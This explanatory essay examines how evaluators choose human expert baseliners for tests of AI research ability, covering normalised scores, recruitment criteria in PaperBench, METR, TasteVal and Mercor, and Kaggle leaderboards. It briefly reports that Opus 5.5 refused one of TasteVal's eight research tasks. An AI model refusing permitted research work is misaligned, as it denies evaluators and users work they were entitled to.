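# Who counts as an expert baseliner in evaluations of machine learning research

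## What is a human expert baseline, and what does the choice of people decide?

Developers and outside evaluators test how well AI systems do machine learning research by giving them small research problems and scoring what they produce. To interpret those scores, they compare them with a human baseline, which is the set of scores that people reach on the same problems. A baseliner is a person who attempts the problems to provide scores for the baseline.

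When a paper reports that a model matches expert researchers, it has compared the model with the baseliners in one study, perhaps only two per task. The evaluator treats them as representative of a larger group, called the reference population, which might be machine learning PhD students, working engineers, or the research staff of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models).

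### What the tasks look like

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) print the full instructions for one such task in *TasteVal*, though they did not use the task in the benchmark. A participant gets a pool of about 5 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages, full of cookie notices, spam and machine translation, and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu, yet every language counts equally in the final score, so part of the problem is deciding how often to repeat the scarce languages. The model's architecture and the training script are fixed, apart from a few settings. The participant has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and can try as many selections as fit in that time. After each trial, the participant sees the model's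 loss on a set of text from outside the training pool. The loss on a second, hidden set decides the result.

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens in the test text. Lower is better. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.8% on the correct token, and a loss of 3.4 to about 3.3%.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to cut the time it takes to train a small language model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the speedrun to compare agents with people, and started its agents from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. AIRS-Bench, the test suite used for the experiments in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), has 20 tasks from state-of-the-art papers. An agent gets the training data, the test inputs and 24 hours on one H200 processor, but no starter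 code.

All of these end in a number that a program can compute, which makes them easy to mark but limits what they cover. METR points out that many parts of AI research and development have no ready-made quantity to maximise. Deciding which problem deserves a month of work is one example. Even a well-chosen set of baseliners therefore only supports a claim about optimising a measurable quantity under a budget.

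A loss of 3.4 can be used to rank models against each other, but it doesn't show whether a competent person would have reached it in an afternoon or failed to reach it in a month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty by expressing AI performance in units of human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR, most tests of AI research ability report no human baseline, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours of work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents for business uses, also describes such baselines as rare.

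### The normalised score

Once a human score exists, evaluators commonly rescale everything around it. They first make a naive baseline, a deliberately weak submission that marks zero on the task's scale. In the data-selection task it might be documents picked at random. The normalised score then places the naive baseline at 0 and the human baseline at 1, a formula that Jaffe and Sherburn use:

normalised score = (score − naive baseline) ÷ (human baseline − naive baseline)

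Suppose a naive baseline has a loss of 4.0, a model reaches 3.4, and the human baseliner, a PhD student, reaches 3.6. The model's normalised score is (3.4 − 4.0) ÷ (3.6 − 4.0), or 1.5. (The minus signs cancel, so the formula works whether high or low numbers are good.) If a specialist in choosing training data had done the task instead and reached 3.2, the same run of the model would score −0.6 ÷ −0.8, or 0.75. A paper could therefore report that the model's improvement over the naive baseline was 1.5 times an expert's, or only three quarters of an expert's, depending on who the baseliner was.

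| Baseliner | Human loss | Model's score, naive baseline 4.0 | Model's score, naive baseline 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | 3.6 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Specialist | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the scores with a weaker naive baseline. This moves both scores closer to 1, so the gap between the two baseliners looks smaller. It cannot move a score from one side of 1 to the other, because a score above 1 means the model beat the person, and only the choice of person can change whether it did.

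Swapping one baseliner for another multiplies every model's score on that task by the same factor, here one half, so the ranking of models on that task stays the same. Across several tasks, whether the ranking changes depends on how the evaluator averages the scores. Suppose model A scores 1.5 and 0.5 on two tasks while model B scores 0.9 on both. Plain averages put A ahead, 1.0 to 0.9. If the specialist replaces the student on the first task, A drops to 0.75 and 0.5, an average of about 0.63, while B drops to 0.45 and 0.9, an average of about 0.68. B now leads, although neither model's work changed. With a geometric mean (multiply the scores, then take the root), the ranking would stay the same, because a constant factor on one task changes every model's mean by the same proportion. Jaffe and Sherburn use a geometric mean across tasks, and AIRS-Bench uses a plain average.

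Changing the baseliners tends to distort the level of a result more than its trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares its own time horizons with METR's. METR timed professional contractors with about five years' experience on average and let them use AI assistance on some tasks, whereas the WeirdML analysis uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its reference. It concludes that this difference could shift the absolute horizons but would probably matter less for how fast they double.

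Published results for a single model can vary as widely as the invented ones, depending on the human standard used. *MLExpert* (2026) reports how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized language model, did on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. The model beat the median human score on 62.1% of the tasks, won a medal on 37.9% and won gold on 22.7%. It would be accurate to say either that it did better than the typical entrant on most tasks or that it fell short of gold on more than three quarters of them.

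With only a couple of baseliners, the result also depends on chance. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people attempted each task, neither of them its author, with a soft limit of four hours. The agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks and was at or below both on three, yet neither side was consistently ahead overall. With only one person per task, the result could have favored either side, depending on who was chosen. Participants could also use an AI coding assistant, so their scores are a baseline for people working with AI help rather than unaided people.

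### Four grounds for calling someone an expert

A paper could call both the student and the specialist in the example "experts". Evaluators who use the word rely on some mix of years of experience, recognition by peers, measured performance, and credentials such as a doctorate. Research on expertise in other fields gives reason to doubt that these four criteria identify the same people.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) directly compared the grounds for counting someone as an expert. The researchers ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists from fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants briefly introduced themselves, rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each other to do, and then estimated quantities from their own field for which the researchers knew the true values.

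Credentials often did not predict how highly peers rated a person. In two of the workshops, the correlation between qualifications and peer ratings was close to zero (0.06 and 0.02), which the researchers attributed to every participant holding a relevant postgraduate qualification. An evaluator who recruits only people with machine learning doctorates has the same problem, because a degree they all hold can't show how their peers would rate each of them.

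Years of experience correlated with reputation in all six workshops (0.49 to 0.84), but not reliably with degrees. In the risk analysis workshop, where experience and reputation were most closely correlated (0.84), reputation and qualifications were only weakly correlated (0.20), so a panel chosen by years of experience could easily have included different people from one chosen by degrees. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) call it "risky" to treat experience as equivalent to expertise.

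Peer recognition was a poor predictor of accuracy. Across two rounds of estimates in each workshop, its correlation with error ran from −0.47 to 0.22, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Nine were negative, meaning that better-regarded people came closer to the truth, so there may be a weak link that groups of 13 to 25 people answering 5 to 10 questions were too small to show. The questions also tested estimation, which is quite different from training a model. Still, it is hard to defend reputation as a substitute for a test on this evidence, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing is the only way to find the accurate people. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the more extreme example of an "expert" astrologer, who can reason consistently and even eloquently with no link to performance.

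Measured performance can identify experts only where there is a standard to measure against. Where there is one, it seems that performance should override the other criteria. An amateur who holds a speedrun record has no credentials but is plainly good at the speedrun. Weiss and colleagues observe that many professions lack such a standard; no outcome shows whether a film review or a prison sentence was right. One alternative is to score people on whether they respond differently to different cases and consistently to the same case. When Weiss and colleagues tried such an index on 20 students doing mental arithmetic, which has correct answers, its ranking of the students correlated only 0.46 with a ranking by accuracy. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68.

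Automatic scoring helps with machine learning tasks because the score is the standard. But if an evaluator lets several people attempt a task and then calls the top scorer the expert, the reasoning is circular, because the result defines the reference used to judge it. Having candidates complete a trial task, called a work sample, before admitting them avoids this problem but creates extra work for everyone involved.

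### Which people each claim needs

How skilled the baseliners should be depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is reasonable for claims about human cognition in general but would be useless for machine learning research, because most of the people in it could not begin the task. In practice, evaluators often choose the people first and the claim afterwards. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers tend to use whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and that what counts as "human-level" then depends on the sample as much as on the system. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)*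 (2025), written for chemical and biological evaluations, ask developers to state how many people took part and how they recruited them.

In machine learning research, a baseline usually has to support one of three claims. The most modest is that the model matches a typical practitioner. The reference population for this claim is everyone who does this kind of work for a living, and the evaluator needs enough of them to find the middle of the distribution, without favouring the strongest or the most available. The student and the specialist in the worked example would not be enough, even together. This population is hard to sample. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead used language models to estimate how long the median AI researcher would take, and the post states that this leaves its analysis with no ground truth.

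Forecasts about automation need a different group, the people whose work the model would take over. These people may be stronger or weaker than the typical practitioner, depending on the employer, and they usually already know the problem well. METR follows this logic in its work on the speedrun, where it recommends pricing human effort at the wage of those who would ordinarily be working on the problem. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply about 16 hours of labour for each further 1% of speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR found that people became more cost-effective than the agents at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Newcomers to the speedrun would presumably need many more hours for each 1%, so the same agents would have stayed competitive with them up to larger budgets and could have seemed closer to replacing the people who do the work.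 METR describes its estimates of human effort as highly uncertain.

To claim that a model equals the best in the field, an evaluator needs to compare it with the record, which requires no recruiting. AIRS-Bench does this by giving the best publicly known result a score of 1. A model that beats the record on a task has also beaten the typical practitioner, whereas beating two or three hired people does not show where the top of the field is. But whoever set the record chose the problem and had their own time and hardware, while the agent has 24 hours and one processor, so an agent that falls short may still be ahead of most researchers working under the same limits. And because the tasks come from published papers, a model may have seen the winning method in its training data. METR raises the same worry about the speedrun, where an agent that knows of later records would appear more capable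 than it would be on unsolved problems.

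## Whom have evaluators recruited as baseliners?

Where no public record of human performance exists, evaluators have to find people and pay them to attempt the tasks. Some have looked first at degrees, some at results on a trial task and some at a list of employers, and each approach brings in different people.

### People with machine learning doctorates

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measures how well AI agents replicate published research. For the human comparison, the researchers hired people who had a machine learning doctorate or were studying for one. An agent gets the text of a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and has to write code that reproduces its main experiments, without looking at the original code. For each of 20 papers, the researchers and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric that breaks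 the replication into 69 to 1,963 small requirements. A language model marks each requirement pass or fail, and the score is the weighted share that the submission meets.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people, from Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Cornell, Purdue, TU Wien and UMass Amherst. They screened the candidates' CVs, then gave them a technical test on machine learning and git, a tool for tracking changes to code. They call the group "top ML PhDs", which is hard to check because they do not report how many applicants the screening turned away. Their criterion would admit both a first-year PhD student and someone who finished a PhD ten years ago, but they thank eight participants by name, so readers can look up how senior each one was.

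The eight attempted only four of the 20 papers. The researchers collected three independent attempts at each, so some of the eight must have attempted more than one paper. One paper was about fitting simulators to data, one about reinforcement learning agents that can take on new goals without further training, one about keeping a language model to its prompt, and one about adapting a trained model to unfamiliar data. Few people know all of these fields well, so the researchers gave participants the papers they felt most confident about replicating. This probably raised the human score compared with assigning papers at random, and it means the baseline represents PhDs working on papers they think they can replicate.

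Participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the researchers graded all three attempts at each paper, and only the participant with the best attempt continued. The hours participants recorded on their timesheets included time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so 48 recorded hours could mean much less than 48 hours of a person's work.

The best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours on three of the papers. OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The researchers left out the fourth paper because its human attempt stopped at 24 hours. The 41.4% therefore comes from three attempts, one per paper, each by whoever was ahead after a week.

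Starace and colleagues call this best-of-three result an "expert" score. Keeping the best attempt usually selects a strong member of the pool, but whether that person is an expert depends on who was in the pool. If three people are drawn at random from a pool, the best of them will on average be at its 75th percentile (for k people, the average is k ÷ (k + 1)). There is also a one in eight chance that all three come from the bottom half, which would put the "expert" below the pool's median. With two people per task, the average falls to the 67th percentile and the chance of a below-median best rises to one in four.

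The result also depends on the time limit. o1 was ahead of the PhDs early on but barely improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it only after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people may have spent the first hours digesting the paper. With a limit of one working day, the evaluators would have reported that o1 beat the same eight people.

Even the best attempts fell far short of a full replication. The humans met 72.4% of the requirements for writing correct code, 20.4% of those for running the experiments, and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results. In 48 hours, the PhDs in this study mostly got the code written but ran out of time for the experiments. Their performance is a fair standard for a model under a similar time limit, but a low one for claiming that a model can replicate research as well as a researcher, who would normally have longer.

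### Contractors who pass a trial task

METR put much less weight on degrees when it hired. Its job advertisement from around the start of 2025, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour for attempting tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Applicants had to do well on a paid sample task, which METR expected to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours, but they did not need "legible credentials". The work was remote and open to people anywhere in the world.

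Selecting baseliners by work sample instead of credentials let in people whom a doctorate requirement would have excluded, such as a self-taught engineer who writes fast code for graphics processors. But one short task can test only one kind of skill. Someone who fixes a bug quickly in an hour-long trial may be bad at deciding which of ten experiments to run over a week.

The advertisement appeared on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand, part of a movement that has long been interested in the risks of AI. A listing there reaches engineers who share that interest, although METR may well have advertised elsewhere too. The pay also favoured people who worked fast, which suits a measurement of how long tasks take. On top of the hourly rate, METR offered anyone who completed a task $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average, and whoever finished first another $100 per average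 hour. On a task that took four hours on average, someone who came first in three hours would earn $300 in wages and $600 in bonuses. On tasks with a continuous score, the larger bonus went to the highest scorer instead.

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors whose times went into METR's time horizons were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They averaged about five years' experience, and the software engineers had more than the machine learning specialists. Their credentials were fairly conventional, even though the advertisement did not ask for any. However, they were not necessarily the people who answered the advertisement, because the researchers mostly reused times from an existing set of tasks called HCAST.

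HCAST covers machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. Contractors made about 460 attempts at its tasks, and Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful ones. They used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They excluded unfinished attempts, and how this affects the times depends on who gave up and why. For 21 of the 97 tasks, they had no successful baseline and estimated the time themselves.

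Other people provided the baselines for the rest of the task set. METR's own employees timed 66 tasks that each took seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. For the hardest machine learning work, the researchers reused the human scores from RE-Bench, which they describe as a set of open-ended research engineering tasks meant to take an expert about eight hours each. They counted a model as successful on one of these tasks if it reached the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. A single time horizon therefore combines results from contractors working quickly to earn a bonus, salaried staff answering quick questions, and engineers trying to get the best score they could in a working day.

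Contractors usually lack familiarity with the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on five issues (recorded bugs or requests for changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the repository's maintainers. At those ratios, an issue that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should usually succeed on that issue if its length is measured by the maintainer's time, but usually fail if it is measured by the contractor's.

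The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the same issues. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. Five issues are thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a capable outsider. If so, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's scale might save an experienced maintainer much less than eight hours, which matters for forecasts about automating insiders' work.

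Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would bias results the other way, making tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical employee. They do not estimate the size of this effect, so it is unclear how far it offsets the baseliners' lack of context.

METR's newer time horizons rely mostly on estimated human times for the longest tasks. METR released a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists that version as the current one. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR reports that it measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. These tasks matter most for strong models, since only they can reveal the limits of a model that completes nearly all the shorter ones.

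### Researchers from well-known organisations

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who had both worked on PaperBench, recruited differently when they built TasteVal. They hired 24 people for its eight tasks, all with research experience directly related to their task. These people had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt on each became the expert baseline.

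A list of employers is limited evidence of expertise. "Recently worked at" covers a summer intern as well as a senior scientist, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not give the baseliners' roles or how many came from each organisation. They also do not describe how they found the baseliners or whether they tested them first. Without those details, readers have to rely on the employers' hiring decisions as the screening test. Those decisions may have been demanding, but they were for jobs that could have been quite different from the task.

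Other parts of the study design made up for some of this. Before starting, each participant spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field of their task and wrote a short literature review, knowing only in outline what the problem would be. This gave people whose research was slightly off-topic time to catch up without using their computing budget. Participants then had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, to use within 120 hours. Half of them worked more than 67 hours.

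TasteVal's baseliners also wrote no code. They described each experiment in words to the Coder, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which carried it out and reported back, so programming skill would give them no advantage. The models under test worked through the same Coder. The baseliners could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In TasteVal, "expert" therefore means someone good at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, which is a narrower set of skills than PaperBench required of its participants.

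These baseliners submitted competent, fairly conventional work. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort the submissions by how new their methods were. Of the human submissions, 72% combined published techniques in a new arrangement, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a borrowed technique. None of the sorted submissions, human or model, introduced a component that was missing from the literature. The strongest human runs stood out for their care with noise. In their first experiment, these participants measured how much results varied from run to run, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

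Jaffe and Sherburn report a "large variance in human performance" and plot only the 30th to 70th percentile of attempts. The 24 attempts average three for each of the eight tasks. If exactly three people, drawn at random from a pool of qualified researchers, attempted each task, there would be about a two in three chance that the best attempt on at least one task was below the pool's median. Hiring more people would reduce this risk, but each attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, or roughly $220,000 for all 24.

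Participants spent some of their effort learning to work with the Coder. An automatic monitor checked every experiment description and rejected any that left research decisions to the Coder or told it how to write the code. Runs in the expert baseline had an average of 5.62 proposals rejected, against 0.52 for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model and the strongest in the study. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for descriptions that left out too much. Across all human attempts, rejections per proposal were 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10.

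Jaffe and Sherburn do not think the rejections are clear evidence that unfamiliar procedures held the humans back, because a rejected proposal used no computing time and the benchmark measures efficiency in computing time. That seems right about the rejections, and no human attempt ran out of its 120 hours. But people still learning what the Coder needs to be told may also design simpler or clumsier experiments, which would not show up in a count of rejections. A second attempt by the same people on a new task would show how much this matters.

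The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If the best human finishes a task after 40 hours and a model passes that human's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model instead reaches a lower final score after 40 hours, and the human passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and then over tasks.

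Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Roughly, if the best human attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach some score, the model would take about 17, with an interval of about 9 to 35. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when everyone is compared on the other seven. By the same measure o1, which PaperBench's participants beat by 41.4% to 26.6%, has a multiplier of 0.07, so PaperBench's result is a poor guide to how people compare with the models of late 2026.

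The multiplier looks more impressive than the difference in final results. Opus 5.5's normalised score averaged 1.14, slightly better than the best human's, and it took less than half the computing time. A person who improved on the naive baseline by 14% more than the best human did on each task would have matched its final scores. Such people could well exist, given how much the participants varied, but matching its speed would be harder.

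The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the human results fixed, so it does not account for the chance that another 24 people would have done better or worse. The true uncertainty about whether Opus 5.5 beats "experts" is therefore wider than 1.15 to 4.37, and the lower end is already close to 1. For two other strong models, Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60), the published interval includes 1.

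The human reference combines the attempts at each task, using for each score the shortest computing time in which any attempt reached it. If one participant started quickly and another finished well, the reference follows the first early on and the second later. Possibly no participant matched it at every point, so beating it is a stronger result than beating the same people one at a time.

### Credentials and a trial together

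Mercor, a company that hires people for AI training and evaluation work, combines most of these requirements. The job site hackajob carries Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, which describes the people it wants as "strong human reference points" for AI agents. Applicants need at least three years of machine learning experience. Time in a PhD programme counts towards this, but undergraduate and master's study does not. They must also have attended a top-100 university or worked at one of the largest technology companies or somewhere comparable, and have strong practical experience in at least one of five areas:

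- pretraining, meaning training language models from scratch
- reinforcement learning
- post-training, meaning fine-tuning and aligning a model that already exists
- dataset curation
- model architecture

Applicants who meet these conditions must still complete a work trial, which is a full research task with a fixed budget of time and computing. They record their screens throughout and fill in a questionnaire before and after. Mercor hires people for longer-term work of at least 20 hours a week only after the trial.

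Mercor's filters exclude people whom other evaluators would have accepted. A second-year doctoral student could have joined PaperBench but would fall short of Mercor's three-year minimum unless they had worked in the field before. A self-taught engineer with neither a qualifying university nor a qualifying employer could have passed METR's trial task but would never reach Mercor's. A speedrun record would not help either of them. The university rule requires only that someone attended, and Mercor does not name the ranking it uses.

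Since every applicant has to do a trial anyway, the university and employer rule is probably useful mainly for saving time, because a long trial takes the applicant and the evaluator many hours. But the resulting group represents researchers with conventional careers, even if others would have done just as well in the trial. Asking for depth in one of five areas seems more useful, since an evaluator can use it to match people to tasks. The areas are broad, though, so someone who has spent years training language models from scratch may have little experience balancing nine languages in a fixed amount of text.

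Mercor also allows AI coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code and ChatGPT. PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot too, whereas METR ruled out language models entirely in its advertisement. An expert working with an assistant contributes only part of the score, and that part shrinks as assistants improve. The same engineer, allowed the same kinds of tools, would probably produce a much higher baseline in 2026 than in early 2025. Matching Mercor's baseliners is a harder test than matching the same people unaided. Companies might care more about the comparison with assisted baseliners, since their researchers already work with AI tools.

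The four recruiters chose experts using different combinations of credentials, experience and tests of performance. None mentions asking other researchers whom they regard as good, another usual way of identifying experts. The table shows what each recruiter has made public.

| Recruiter | People sought | Channel | Entry test | Took part | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues (PaperBench) | Machine learning PhD students and graduates | Not stated | CV screen, then a technical test | 8 people, 12 attempts at 4 papers | 41.4% for the best attempts on 3 papers after 48 hours; o1 scored 26.6% |
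| METR, contractors | Skilled engineers, credentials optional | Job advertisement, including on a community website | Paid sample task of 15 minutes to 8 hours | About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks | 286 successful attempts, which set the task lengths |
| Kwa and colleagues, METR staff | Employees with relevant expertise | In-house | None stated | 249 attempts at tasks lasting seconds | 236 successful attempts |
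| Jaffe and Sherburn (TasteVal) | Researchers with related experience, recently at well-known organisations | Not stated | None stated; 4 to 16 hours of paid reading before the task | 24 people, at least 2 on each of 8 tasks | Best attempt per task set to 1; Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 |
| Mercor | Three years' experience, top-100 university or large technology employer, depth in one of five areas | Job site | Full work trial | Not stated | None published in the advertisement |

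## What do competition participants stand for?

Evaluators can also get human scores without hiring anyone, by reusing the results of a public machine learning contest. The organiser publishes a problem, some data and a scoring rule, and anyone may enter. Later, an evaluator gives an AI agent the same problem and works out where it would have ranked. A popular contest supplies a thousand human scores on one task instead of two or three. The evaluator pays for none of them, whereas each attempt in TasteVal cost over $9,000. But the evaluator has no control over who took part and often knows almost nothing about them.

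### Kaggle medals as a human score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's benchmark of machine learning engineering, compares AI agents with people who entered Kaggle contests. The researchers started with 5,673 finished contests, dropped those organised by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. In one of them, entrants predict how fast mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, and in those cases the researchers set aside part of the public training data as a new test set. They then check where the agent's score would have fallen on the contest's final leaderboard.

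Kaggle awards medals by finishing place, and the cut-offs depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

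In a Kaggle contest with 250 teams, 40% of teams win at least a bronze medal, compared with about 10% in a contest with 999 teams. The cut-offs are meant to make a medal mean about the same at any contest size, which works only if most of the extra teams in a large contest are weak. Chan and colleagues apply the same cut-offs to contests in which Kaggle gave no medals.

The main result in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested in 2024, earned one in 16.9% of attempts. By February 2026, the best systems on the leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository had reached 61.33%. That figure excludes two systems whose developers acknowledged using leaked test answers, one of which reached 77.78%. Developers still grade their agents against these medal cut-offs, as in *Praxist* (2026).

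When Chan and colleagues wrote, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues treat winning a medal in all 75 of their benchmark's contests as comparable to what such people achieve over years. The comparison is loose, because those nine chose their own contests and entrants often have weeks or months for each one, while the agent has 24 hours. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that entrants had only the tools of their day. One of the benchmark's contests, on recognising right whales from sound recordings, dates from 2013, so an agent that wins a medal there has beaten people who had none of the methods invented since.

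### Who enters

Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, analysed Kaggle's public archive for 214 medal contests that closed between 2018 and 2025. These contests had 444,698 entries by 197,561 people, and in 73% of those entries the person worked alone. Yao counts each member of a team as a separate entry, so the share of leaderboard positions held by one person is higher, at least 84%. Kaggle does not prohibit AI assistance, so from about 2023 a solo competitor may well have had a model's help.

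There is much less public information about entrants' jobs and training. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, matches jumps in new Kaggle accounts to events. On one day in March 2025, during a five-day Google course on generative AI, 30,701 people signed up, compared with a daily average of about 17,000 over the previous 90 days. Many people evidently join to learn, but most never enter a medal contest. Kaggle had 13.3 million accounts by May 2023, and the entrants in Yao's data equal less than 2% of that number.

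Surveys of other contests give some idea of who might enter. Almost all respondents in *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (2022) had a degree, but 54% had never entered a machine learning competition before, and only 22% of teams included an expert in the medical subject. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), on a contest that combined forecasting with investment decisions, estimates that about 60% of participants were independent researchers, consultants or data scientists, 25% worked in industry and 15% were academics. Kaggle's mix may differ from both, but neither group looks much like PaperBench's eight PhDs.

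Entrants also vary greatly in how much work they do. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021) reports that, among 299 teams, the top tenth made 49.1 submissions on average, the other nine tenths 8.8, and the bottom tenth 1.4. The rank correlation between submissions and final accuracy was 0.82. This is probably partly because persistence improved results and partly because good teams stayed when they were doing well, but in either case a team's place depends on its hours as well as its skill. M6's organisers, however, found only a minor correlation between submissions and performance.

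In some contests, few of the teams that register appear in the final ranking. A 2025 challenge on AI agents for industrial equipment had 149 registered teams, but the final ranking in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) has 11. In contrast, *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on molecular properties, one of the 75 in MLE-bench, where most teams were still submitting more than three weeks after they began. An evaluator would have to check each contest to know how many of its entrants were serious.

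### How idle entries change the score

Suppose 1,000 teams enter a contest, and 500 of them submit only the organiser's sample file, which shows the format, and finish at the bottom. An agent that places 100th is in the top 10% of the leaderboard and wins a bronze medal, but it is only in the top 20% of the teams that tried. In general, if a share *s* of the teams made no attempt and finished last, the top *p* of the leaderboard is the top *p* ÷ (1 − *s*) of the teams that tried, which here is 10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%.

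Now suppose that only 200 of the remaining 500 worked past the first weekend, and that they took the top 200 places.

| Line on the board | Teams that reach it | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 500 who tried | Share of the 200 who kept going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 12 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Silver | 50 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Bronze | 100 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Median | 500 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

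A bronze medal then marks the middle of the people who worked on the problem. The median is a weaker standard because the 500th team is the weakest one that tried, so an agent could score "above the median" by beating only that team.

Idle entries can also make medals easier to win. If another 1,000 teams submitted the sample file, the field would grow to 2,000 and bronze would go to the top 200 teams, or 40% of the 500 that tried. An agent could then win a medal with a lower score, even though the serious teams' work had not changed.

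The figures are invented, and contests like the molecular one may have far fewer idle teams. But the example shows how wrong a paper could be if it treats a leaderboard as a sample of researchers. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports an agent that beat the median on 51.56% of MLE-bench's tasks and led other agents on gold medals. It concludes that the agent can outdo "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific complex tasks, but its evidence is about the majority of Kaggle entries. Some entrants are researchers, but nobody knows how many, or how many of those made a serious effort.

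In a few contests, even the ranking of the serious teams means little. OpenAI lists three contests in MLE-bench with "crowded" leaderboards, where the top and median scores barely differ. A little luck could move an agent from the middle of these leaderboards to a medal, and the benchmark's new test sets add some randomness too.

One possible fix is to rate the medalists themselves. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) does this with the Elo rating system from chess. Every Kaggle entrant starts at 1,500 and moves up or down after each medal contest according to finishing place. The average rating of the people who won at least a bronze then indicates how strong the opposition was. Past results are an imperfect guide, though, because Yao's index of entrants' earlier medals explained only about 5% of the variation in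 where people finished within a contest. Nearly all of its predictive power came from medals less than a year old. Past results are a better guide at the very top. Among the 10% of entrants whom Kaggle's lifetime tiers ranked highest, 31.8% finished in the top tenth of their contest, against 13.9% of entrants picked at random.

A simpler fix is to count only teams that made at least, say, ten submissions. Kaggle's archive records 18.7 million submissions, so evaluators could apply this cutoff to most contests.

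### The winner as the reference

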